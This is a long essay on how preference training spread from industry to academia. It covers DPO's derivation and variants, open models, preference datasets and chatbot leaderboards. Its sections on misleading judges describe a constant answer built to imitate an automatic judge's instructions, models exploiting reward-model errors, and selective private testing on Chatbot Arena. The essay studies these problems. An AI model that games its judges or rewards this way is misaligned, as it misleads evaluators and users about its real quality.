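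The objection that such work speeds up dangerous AI persisted after this exchange. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that much alignment research hastens catastrophic capabilities even when researchers mean well. He worries mainly about the power that very advanced AI would give people, including easier access to dangerous technologies, so making AI obedient would not resolve his concern.

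### How OpenAI and Anthropic described the work

In 2022, OpenAI presented safety and product value as two benefits of the research behind InstructGPT. It did so before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT's success can't have influenced these statements. But OpenAI was selling access to the models, so it had good reason to describe a more usable product as safer.

Christiano says the research began as a safety project. By his account, the method looked ready for production after his team published a second paper on tuning language models, and some members began applying it to products for customers. That effort, which Ryan Lowe eventually led, became a separate team.

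Dario Amodei, who managed Christiano at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, went further in a later conversation with colleagues, saying that the whole reason for making language models larger was that the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. A colleague added that the safety team also worked on scaling because forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously. Amodei's "whole reason" deserves some skepticism, because he was speaking in hindsight and his company sells large models and presents itself as careful about safety.

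Amodei's account also complicates Christiano's defense. Christiano thought the strongest argument for harm was that safety-minded people had helped train language models, and that RLHF itself was a smaller issue. If OpenAI's safety team scaled up the models in order to use RLHF on them, their work on training the models is hard to separate from RLHF.

Habryka was not a neutral judge of these companies. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him saying that his distrust of Anthropic's plan was one reason for closing the offices his organization ran. He summarized the plan as doing a lot of capabilities research to have "a seat at the table" when AI became dangerous.

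### What academics wrote in 2023

Several groups of university researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, published essays in 2023 about what was left for them to do. Saphra and Cho (2023) wrote in *First Tragedy, then Parse* that many of their colleagues were having an "existential crisis" because of ChatGPT and similar systems.

Ignat and colleagues, members of one American university lab, wrote *Has It All Been Solved?* (2023) partly for new doctoral students who feared they had chosen a dying subject. They complained that people were treating NLP and large language models as the same thing. One program's list of the experts it wanted included large language models alongside computer vision and machine learning, but left out NLP. In response, the lab listed thesis topics outside the area of large language models, sorted into fundamental, responsible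 and applied research.

In *Defining a New NLP Playground* (2023), Li, Han and colleagues worried that research would become more uniform and require more resources, and wrote that the change had put many academics, especially doctoral students, at a disadvantage. They proposed more than 20 directions for dissertations, from theoretical analysis to applications in other disciplines. Julian Togelius and Georgios Yannakakis, professors who study AI and games, gave their 2023 essay *Choose Your Weapon* the subtitle "Survival Strategies for Depressed AI Academics". Both are also cofounders of a company, modl.ai, so they have ties to industry as well as academia.

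Saphra and Cho were more hopeful because they thought the field had been through this before. They dated the first era of large language models to 2005, when researchers began building machine translation systems on very large tables of word sequences. They concluded from that history that differences in scale are temporary and that researchers can help reduce them. They also argued that data was still a bigger bottleneck than hardware for many applications, and that nobody had worked out how to evaluate models realistically.

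These essays support part of the commercial explanation. Industry's success clearly changed what academics thought was worth doing, and the list of wanted experts shows how that pressure could reach a university. But the essays don't describe professors rushing to solve companies' problems, and Ignat's lab recommended working on different ones. The complaints about resources fit the explanation based on cheap open models at least as well as the commercial one, since researchers who felt excluded by cost had a strong reason to take up methods they could afford.

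Some researchers were interested in preference training before ChatGPT made it famous. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, written soon after the InstructGPT paper, lists several follow-up projects: better reward models, more efficient use of old data, ways to handle disagreement between people, and experiments to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the preference data. Most of these are technical questions that a researcher could take up without any interest in safety.

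That is one person's reaction, and the 2023 essays come from only a handful of groups. The essays probably overrepresent people who felt threatened, because a student who downloaded LLaMA that spring and happily started a paper on reward models had little reason to write about the future of the field.

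## Open models, direct preference optimization and falling costs

In early 2022 the strongest language models were private, and reinforcement learning on the weaker public ones was expensive and unstable. By the end of 2023 a small group could use preference data to train a reasonably good chatbot in an afternoon. Academics may therefore have taken up this work after ChatGPT because they had become more interested in it or because it had become feasible for them.

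### What a chatbot cost in the spring of 2023

Meta's LLaMA models, released in February 2023, removed the first obstacle. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) described four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks and could run on a single graphics processor (GPU). Other organizations had already published large models, including OPT, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, but Touvron and colleagues considered none of them competitive with the stronger private ones. Training the largest LLaMA model took about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 GPUs, or roughly a million GPU-hours.

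Adapting such a model cost almost nothing by comparison. On March 13, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of the smallest LLaMA. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues wrote in *Alpaca* (2023) that they started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, then used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. Training took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100.

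Alpaca's quality is less certain than its cost. Five of the students who made Alpaca compared its answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. They acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and diversity, and that Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003 did.

Vicuna followed on March 30. A group of students and professors from Berkeley and four other universities trained LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) gives a training cost of about $140 for the 7-billion-parameter version and $300 for the 13-billion-parameter one. The group kept costs down by using spot instances, which are spare cloud computers that the provider can take back at any moment. Without them, it would have paid about $500 and $1,000. In what the group called a "fun and non-scientific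 evaluation", GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions, and the larger Vicuna's total score was 92 percent of ChatGPT's.

These prices leave out salaries, failed experiments and, above all, the cost of pretraining the base model. LMSYS put the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA at 82,000 GPU-hours, about 3,400 times the 24 GPU-hours used for Alpaca's training run.

Larger models still needed more memory than most universities had. Ordinary training of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA takes more than 780 gigabytes of GPU memory, or about 12 bytes per parameter, because the software stores each parameter together with information about how to change it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from 2021, avoids most of this memory use by keeping the original parameters fixed and training a small number of added ones. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million parameters. LoRA might add to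 it the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together have 65,536 parameters, or 0.4 percent as many.

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) also compressed the frozen parameters to four bits each. At half a byte per parameter, a 65-billion-parameter model takes up about 33 gigabytes. The University of Washington team trained one in 24 hours on a single 48-gigabyte GPU. They also trained more than 1,000 models of various sizes to compare datasets, and found that 9,000 good examples produced a better chatbot than 450,000 examples from an older academic collection. Few university groups could have run an experiment of that size with ordinary training.

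But Alpaca, Vicuna and the QLoRA chatbots didn't need preference data, because they were trained to imitate examples, many of them written by OpenAI's models. Cheap open models first led academics to instruction tuning. Preference training remained difficult until researchers found a way to do it without reinforcement learning.

### How direct preference optimization works

That method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, published in May 2023. It starts from the same goal as RLHF: a model π that earns a high reward r without straying far from the starting model π₀, at a price set by β. RLHF searches for this model by trial and error, but a formula for the best possible one already existed:

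π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. If β is 0.1 and the starting model gives two answers the same probability, the best model will produce an answer with a reward 0.1 higher 2.7 times as often as the other. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer to the prompt, makes the probabilities add up to one.

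To check that this is the optimum, substitute π\* into the RLHF objective for a single prompt. With a little algebra the objective becomes:

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and π\* are identical, so no other model can do better than π\*.

The formula is of little direct use, because nobody can add up a quantity over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

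r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Anyone who had the best model could work out the reward from its probabilities, except for a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

That term disappears in the next step. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other therefore cancels β log Z(x), the only part that was impossible to calculate:

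P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( β log( π\*(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − β log( π\*(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ) )

Now the probability of a human choice depends only on two language models. The last step puts the model in training, π, in the place of π\* and adjusts it until the choices that people actually made become as probable as possible. With y₁ as the chosen answer and y₂ as the rejected one, training reduces:

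loss = −log σ( β log( π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − β log( π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ) )

Direct preference optimization uses the same loss that developers use to train a reward model, but replaces the score with β times a log-ratio. The language model serves as its own reward model, so developers don't need a separate one.

At the start of training, π and π₀ are the same, so both log-ratios and the margin (the quantity inside σ) are zero, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose that after some training the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +1, so it is now 2.7 times as probable as at the start, and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −1. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (1 − (−1)) = 0.2. The model now gives the human choice a probability of 55 percent, and the loss is 0.598.

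A probability of 95 percent would require a gap of about 29 between the log-ratios. If the two answers moved equally far in opposite directions, one would become more than two million times as probable and the other less probable by the same factor. Changes this large are possible because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words. In an answer 200 words long, an average change of about 8 percent per word is enough.

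The worse the model currently ranks a pair, the more that pair influences training. Each pair's correction is weighted by one minus the probability the model gives to the human choice. This weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.45 in the example, and it would be 0.55 if the model had moved equally far in the wrong direction. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make a model produce nonsense.

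A weakness of the loss is that it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. In the example, values of −1 and −3 would also give a loss of 0.598, even though the chosen answer has become less probable than it was at the start.

In theory, DPO optimizes the same objective as RLHF, assuming that Bradley–Terry describes people's choices correctly and that training finds the true optimum. With limited data, however, the two methods can produce different models. The practical differences mattered more to small research groups. RLHF involves training several models and using one of them to generate new answers throughout the process. DPO needs only a fixed list of answer pairs and the probability of each answer under two models, and Xiao and Zhu describe it as "supervised learning-like". A student who could run instruction tuning could probably run DPO too.

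### From DPO to Zephyr

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, on models with up to 6 billion parameters. They used OpenAI's published comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO's. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58 percent of the time.

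For dialogue, the team used 170,000 conversations with human preference labels that Anthropic had released. They also tested a publicly available model that others had trained with PPO on the same data, but no prompt or setting they tried made it better than a smaller model with no preference training. This result is as much evidence of weaknesses in the open RLHF tools of the time as of DPO's strengths. An academic who followed the standard method with the available data and software could have ended up without a publishable result.

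The first well-known chatbot trained with DPO was Zephyr, released in October 2023 by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from Mistral 7B, an open model from a French company, and trained it on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. They then applied DPO to a collection of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers that different models had written and GPT-4 had rated. For each prompt, they used the highest-rated answer as the chosen one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one. The team, which included Lambert, used no human labels.

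A typical training run took two to four hours on 16 A100s, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. At the price Stanford paid for Alpaca, at most about $4 per GPU-hour, a run would cost between $130 and $270. This excludes the cost of GPT-4's 256,000 ratings, which another group had already collected and published.

On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times as large that Meta had trained by RLHF on a great deal of human feedback, scored 6.86. Much of Zephyr's success probably came from its base model, since Mistral's own instruction-tuned version of that model had already scored 6.84. Zephyr was also much worse than the leading private models at math and coding. Although the paper's title includes the word "alignment", Tunstall and colleagues studied only helpfulness, not whether the model gave harmful answers or illegal advice.

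### Why one loss led to so many variants

In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), Sun, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA list ten training objectives that researchers proposed after DPO and call the result a "complex and fragmented landscape". *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) has more than 200 references, though many of them must concern other subjects.

DPO's form made this easy, because the loss fits on one line and has parts that a researcher can replace separately: the function σ, the comparison with the starting model, the use of pairs, and the division into two training stages. Four of the best-known variants each change at least one of these.

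| Variant | What it changes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | Aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios | To stop pushing a pair apart once the gap is wide enough |
| KTO | Learns from single answers marked good or bad | To use thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which is easier to collect than pairs |
| ORPO | Adds a preference term to the instruction-tuning loss and drops the starting model | To do both kinds of training in one stage, with less memory |
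| SimPO | Averages over an answer's length, drops the starting model and demands a minimum margin | To keep length from distorting the comparison, and to save memory |

In IPO, the loss for a pair is (d − 1/(2β))², where d is the gap between the log-ratios. With β at 0.1, the target gap is 5. The pair in the earlier example has a gap of 2, so its loss is 9, down from 25 at the start of training. If the gap grows beyond 5, the loss rises again. DPO's loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes, so training tends to exaggerate a preference that one person may have expressed only once, perhaps by mistake.

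SimPO's loss is:

loss = −log σ( (β/|y₁|) log π(y₁|x) − (β/|y₂|) log π(y₂|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the length of an answer and γ is the minimum margin. Every additional word lowers an answer's total probability, so without the division by |y| a long answer would score lower than a short one of the same quality.

Each of these changes addresses a real problem and is a convenient size for an academic paper, requiring a short derivation, a few new lines of code, a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model and a public dataset. The number of variants is therefore poor evidence that companies were asking for them, since we would expect many variants if many researchers suddenly had a problem that was inexpensive to study and an existing method to beat.

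### What later comparisons found

Most papers on these methods train on public data and report scores on public benchmarks, a practice Sun and colleagues considered unreliable. They trained the same model on two sets of prompts, one clearly better suited to the questions in MT-Bench, but the MT-Bench scores fluctuated too much to show any difference between the two. A small gain on a benchmark like this is weak evidence that a variant improves on DPO.

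For a cleaner test, they replaced the human judge with an existing reward model from NVIDIA. That model labeled all the training pairs and scored the finished models, so the team could measure how well each method learned the preferences it was trained on. The figures below show how often the reward model scored each trained model's response higher than that of its instruction-tuned starting point, on prompts from real users.

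| Method | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| SimPO | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| KTO | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, scored by the true judge | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| NVIDIA's own online method, scored by the true judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, scored by a learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.6% |

DPO and SimPO performed almost equally well. KTO did worse, but the test used paired preference data, and KTO's main advantage is that it does not need pairs. The experiments did not include IPO or ORPO, and the budget allowed only one run per method for the larger model.

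The comparison with reinforcement learning gave mixed results. An algorithm that had the true judge score new answers during training did better than DPO on the small model and slightly worse on the large one, while NVIDIA's own method beat DPO on both. But if the judges are people, they can't score every new answer, so developers have to train a reward model on the recorded choices. With such a reward model, reinforcement learning barely improved the models. The learned reward kept rising while the true judge's scores fell, because the models were exploiting errors in the reward model.

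This helps explain why DPO suited universities. An academic with a fixed set of human comparisons and no way to collect more was in exactly the situation where DPO worked best. The result depends on the quality of the reward model, though, and Sun and colleagues did not try to train an especially good one. They also did not test PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI had used. They cite research which found that the reward implicit in a DPO model usually generalizes worse to unfamiliar data than a separate reward model does.

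### What the dates can show

If academics already wanted to study preference alignment and lacked only the means, we would expect them to have used whatever tools were available before ChatGPT and to have moved quickly whenever better ones came out. If ChatGPT created their interest, activity should have picked up in the three months between its release and LLaMA's, even without better tools.

| Date | Release | Kind of training | Stated cost |
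|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | The TRL software library for reinforcement learning, GPT-J, LoRA | Tools and a base model | – |
| April 2022 | Anthropic's preference data | Data for preference training | – |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 | Preference training, by OpenAI | – |
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Base models | About a million GPU-hours for the largest |
| March 13, 2023 | Alpaca | Instruction tuning | Less than $600 |
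| March 30, 2023 | Vicuna | Instruction tuning | $140 to $300 |
| May 2023 | QLoRA | Instruction tuning | One GPU for 24 hours |
| May 2023 | DPO | Preference training | – |
| October 2023 | Zephyr | Instruction tuning, then preference training | Two to four hours on 16 GPUs |

Before ChatGPT, academics seem to have made little use of the public tools for training language models on preferences. The three leading conferences accepted 48 safety papers in 2022, but that count includes all safety topics, and nobody appears to have counted the early papers, on safety or anything else, that used Anthropic's data. Academics had separately studied learning from preferences, mostly in robotics-style problems and mathematical theory. Rafailov and colleagues cite work of this kind from 2014.

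The low number could mean that academics weren't interested or that the tools weren't good enough. Anthropic's data had been public for only seven months when ChatGPT came out, which is barely enough time to finish a paper. The failure of the public PPO model suggests that many who tried would have been disappointed. Taori and colleagues gave the second explanation in March 2023, writing that academic research on instruction-following models had "been difficult" because no accessible model came close to OpenAI's. They had a reason to stress the shortage, since they were justifying the release of their own model, but the weakness of the earlier open models supports their claim.

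The period between ChatGPT and LLaMA is too short to show whether interest or new tools drove the research. Self-Instruct, an important university paper from those months, appeared in December 2022 and supplied Alpaca's method of generating examples. It came out weeks after ChatGPT, so most of the work must have been done beforehand. According to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), the Alpaca project took less than two months, so it began in mid-January 2023 at the earliest, after ChatGPT had become famous and possibly before LLaMA was available. It also needed text-davinci-003, which was as new as ChatGPT. Both interest and new tools were in place when the project started, so its timing can't show which of them prompted it.

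The development of direct preference optimization (DPO) did not depend on LLaMA. Rafailov and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, and only Pythia was new in 2023. The preference data from OpenAI and Anthropic and the formulas on which DPO builds were older than ChatGPT. GPT-4 was convenient for judging outputs, but human raters could have done this instead. Somebody could therefore have written essentially the same paper in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT or LLaMA was released.

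A surge of interest in RLHF after ChatGPT is a natural explanation for why nobody developed DPO earlier. But good ideas often arrive later than they could have, so the timing could also be chance, and one paper is a very small sample. Academics waiting for better models would not explain DPO's timing.

DPO's later history fits that claim much better. In the five months between the paper and Zephyr, better open base models and a large set of AI-rated answers became available. Interest in ChatGPT may have led someone to look for an easier method, and open models and cheap data then allowed so many others to use it.

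### Open models as company strategy

Cheap tools and commercial demand are hard to treat as rival explanations, because companies supplied most of the tools. Taori and colleagues wrote that Alpaca depended "directly and critically" on others' work, and thanked Meta for the model, OpenAI for showing what was possible and Hugging Face for the training code. Most of the $600 went to OpenAI for the use of its model. Vicuna's training data existed only because so many people were using ChatGPT. Zephyr combined a company's base model with answers and ratings from other companies' models, and its developers worked for a company whose business depends on open models.

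Touvron and colleagues trained LLaMA's small models for much longer than the research of the time recommended, because a small model is cheaper to run once it has many users. This commercial choice also produced models that universities could afford to run. Training the largest LLaMA would still have cost roughly $4 million at Alpaca's price per GPU-hour, far more than a typical academic grant would cover.

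Without the resources companies released, this literature would have been smaller and its models worse. It is much harder to show that companies released those resources to get academics to work on preferences. Touvron and colleagues said they hoped to "democratize the access and study" of language models, and did not mention alignment as a reason. Meta may also have hoped for free improvements, or wanted to weaken rivals that sold access to private models, but those motives would apply to any research on LLaMA. OpenAI, at least, was trying to limit what people could build from its models' output, since its terms prohibited customers from using it to develop competitors. Because of those terms and Meta's license, which barred commercial use, Stanford restricted Alpaca to academic research.

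The objection again applies least to DPO. Its inventors were at Stanford, and one was also at a nonprofit research institute. They acknowledged support from university programs, fellowships and the US Office of Naval Research, and a Stanford center provided some of the computing. GPT-J and Pythia came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that later became a nonprofit. Companies mainly contributed the two preference datasets and GPT-4's judgments.

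Meta, which had released LLaMA in February 2023, soon benefited from academic research in turn. By 2024 it was using a kind of training that university researchers had made practical. Sun and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 3 with repeated rounds of training on fixed preference pairs, the approach to which DPO belongs. They recommend this method for developers who can pay for plenty of human labels.

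## Preference datasets and chatbot leaderboards

To publish a paper about a cheaply trained chatbot, a student needed preference data and a way to show that the chatbot was better than existing ones. Free datasets and public rankings provided both, so within days someone with a new loss function could have a score to compare with published results.

### Four public datasets

Anthropic released the HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") dataset in April 2022. Crowdworkers talked with Anthropic's models and chose between two answers at each turn. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behavior and marked the more harmful answer. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63 percent of the time.

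OpenAssistant was an attempt to do without companies' data. LAION, a German nonprofit, recruited more than 13,500 volunteers, who wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages and ranked one another's replies. Most of the volunteers who answered a survey were young men.

UltraFeedback, led by researchers at Tsinghua University, used GPT-4 instead of people to rate each answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. NVIDIA hired human judges for HelpSteer through Scale AI, a data-labeling company. They scored answers on five qualities, including correctness and verbosity. HelpSteer's license permits commercial use, which matters to businesses because OpenAI restricts what they can build from its models' output.

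| Dataset | Made and paid for by | Judges | Size | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | Anthropic | Paid crowdworkers | About 170,000 comparisons | Dialogue experiments in the DPO paper |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | LAION, its volunteers and sponsors | Volunteers | About 161,000 messages in 35 languages | The 9,000 examples behind the best QLoRA chatbots |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | A group led by Tsinghua University | GPT-4 | 64,000 prompts with four answers each | Zephyr |
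| HelpSteer (2023) and HelpSteer2 (2024) | NVIDIA | Paid contractors | About 37,000 rated answers, then about 10,000 pairs | The reward model that acted as judge in Sun and colleagues' comparison |

Papers on new training methods relied heavily on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Among the papers on the DPO variants described earlier, ORPO used both datasets, SimPO used UltraFeedback, and KTO combined HH-RLHF with OpenAssistant and data from Reddit. The IPO paper needed no dataset because it tested its method only on small artificial problems. HelpSteer has been more important for training reward models than for research on new training methods.

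Researchers who reused shared datasets also inherited their faults. Some of UltraFeedback's prompts come from TruthfulQA, a common test, so a model trained on the full dataset has already seen part of that test. The data company Argilla later found that some very poor answers in UltraFeedback had top overall scores. Only one of the four datasets came from a university, and it used a company's product to judge answers. Later datasets such as PRISM record who gave each judgment so that researchers can study disagreement.

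### Votes and automatic judges

The Berkeley-based group behind Vicuna launched Chatbot Arena in the spring of 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the names. It fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, so a model gains more from beating a strong opponent than a weak one, and two models can be ranked without ever having met. The scores use the same scale as chess ratings:

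P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 percent of their matchups, excluding ties. With a 10-point lead, which can decide first place, it should win 51.4 percent.

The votes reflect what this site's visitors ask and like. Many of those visitors are developers, and the site cuts prompts off at 12,000 characters. One released sample of 33,000 conversations includes dozens of questions that mention *Star Trek* but none that mention Chaucer.

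Collecting votes takes time, so academics mostly used automatic judges during development. The same Berkeley group introduced MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades chatbots' answers to 80 two-part questions. When GPT-4's verdict and a human judge's both showed a clear preference, they matched 85 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent between humans.

AlpacaEval, from Stanford, uses 805 prompts. A version of GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model, which for the second edition was GPT-4 Turbo. A run costs less than $10. The judge liked long answers so much that GPT-4 Turbo's own win rate ranged from 22.9 percent when told to be brief to 64.3 percent when told to be wordy. In 2024 the developers introduced a correction based on this model of the judge:

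P(judge prefers the tested model) = σ(difference in quality + effect of length + effect of the prompt)

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" uses the judge's past choices to estimate how much each choice depends on the models being compared, the difference in length between their answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. It then sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate. With this correction, telling a model to be more concise or more verbose moved its win rate only between 41.9 and 51.6 percent. AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

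RewardBench, which Lambert and others at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, ranks reward models instead of chatbots. It contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and measures how often a reward model scores the better one higher, so random guessing would score 50 percent. A year later the institute published a harder version with several wrong answers for each right one, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on average.

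### Misleading the judge

A program that gives the same answer to every prompt can beat almost every real chatbot on these tests. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues did this with a text that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so GPT-4 misread what it was supposed to compare. The text earned a length-corrected win rate of 86.5 percent on AlpacaEval and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where Zephyr had scored 7.34. A human voter would have rejected it immediately, and nothing suggests that ordinary papers cheated this way. But a high automatic score is not enough evidence of good answers unless someone has read them.

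Even when submissions are honest, a single score hides disagreement. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, argue that leaderboards average over people who want different things and that dataset makers often discard examples on which judges disagree. A model that asks a necessary question may also lose to one that answers confidently. They wrote 91 prompts involving conflicting aims, disagreement between affected groups or missing information, and gave them to four models. Of the 364 responses, 13.7 percent dealt with the difficulty properly, or 27.2 percent counting partial successes. They designed the prompts to expose the problem, so the figures don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

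### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena seemed harder to manipulate because people choose the questions and judge the answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of its comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. They began investigating after a Cohere model seemed to receive fewer comparisons than private rivals.

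"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that companies could test several unnamed versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish the score of only one. It identified 27 such versions that Meta tested in early 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, as well as ten from Google and none from academic labs. NeurIPS published the paper later that year, with an abstract that attributes the 27 versions to "one provider".

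Picking the best of several scores inflates the result because every score contains some luck. If equally good versions have scores with a standard deviation of s points, the best of 10 will on average be about 1.5s above the mean and the best of 50 about 2.2s above it. The inflation therefore depends on s, and the two sides assumed very different values. Singh and colleagues' summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, which requires an s of 65. Elsewhere they give about 50 points from 20 versions. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects that the researchers chose the variance arbitrarily for a simulation. LMArena's own estimate is 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies an s of about 5, close to what we would expect from random variation in 3,000 votes alone.

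Singh and colleagues also ran a small test on the real site. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlap, but a company choosing between scores would benefit from this kind of chance difference. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that corresponds to a win rate of about 55 percent.

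LMArena said that its policy, public since March 2024, let any provider test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that new votes after release soon remove the effect of luck. This addresses the statistical complaint fairly well, but not the complaint that a company with 27 attempts can find the version that best suits Arena's voters. LMArena considers finding that version a real improvement and a useful service. The software developer Simon Willison thought the organizers' first reply missed the point, since letting companies hide their worse scores encourages them to game the ranking.

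According to Surge AI, a data-labeling company, Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 for the Arena leaderboard. This version answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis. Surge also checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them. Surge sells human judgments to AI companies, so it has an interest in showing that free votes like Arena's are bad.

The dispute over data is easier to resolve. Singh and colleagues estimate that 61.4 percent of Arena's data went to providers of private models, 29.7 percent to providers of open-weight models and 8.9 percent to fully open-source projects. LMArena accused them of reporting open models' share as 8.8 percent instead of 40.9 percent. But the paper's two open categories total 38.6 percent, so most of the disagreement over that share is about which models count as open. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together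 received 68 times as much data as a group of leading academic and nonprofit labs. LMArena says that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience and that the largest companies often have several of them.

Access to Arena's data can raise a developer's score because some prompts recur. About 7 percent of the prompts in a December 2024 sample reappeared word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only how much of the training data came from Arena.

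| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard uses an automatic judge to compare models' answers to a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts, and the win rates here are against a model from Meta. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. LMArena rightly objected that ArenaHard involves no human votes, so a model that doubles its win rate there will not necessarily double it on the real site. The experiment still shows that a model can get much better at Arena-style questions without learning more facts.

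*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes from such findings that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive a model is to typical users. This conclusion goes further than Singh and colleagues' evidence, which concerns unequal access and training on similar prompts. Persuasiveness is a plausible explanation for the votes, but people may also prefer an answer because it is correct.

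LMArena promised to mark retired models and to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in if the provider had tested more than 10 versions at once. The researchers' first recommendation was to publish the scores of versions that companies withdrew, but LMArena didn't promise to do this.

### From Berkeley project to company

By the time of this dispute, the Berkeley project was becoming a business. CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise* reports that it first raised $100 million in May 2025, led by the venture capital firm a16z and UC Investments, the University of California's investment office. LMArena began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses that September. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million, with UC Investments again a lead investor. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the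 companies using its evaluations to improve their models.

The company now calls itself Arena. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Arena was valued at $3.1 billion in its October fundraising and has annualized revenue above $100 million. By June it had collected 82 million votes, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*. Arena earns money from companies whose products it ranks. This gives outsiders a good reason to want the withdrawn scores published, though it is not evidence that the rankings are biased.

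Arena has also moved beyond votes on chat answers. It ranks agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools, and in October it added an alignment ranking, separate from its rankings of which answers people like. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* says the alignment ranking covers unauthorized actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task. Some of Arena's money also goes back to academics through grants for independent research on evaluation.

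### Do preference benchmarks measure safety?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether supposed safety tests measure anything other than general ability. They defined safetywashing as presenting improvements in ability as improvements in safety. Many of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

They started with 26 chat models and 12 tests of ability in areas such as math, medicine and common sense. After putting the tests on a common scale, they found the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most, a standard technique called principal component analysis. This one number captured 70.8 percent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation. Without ties, the formula is:

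ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

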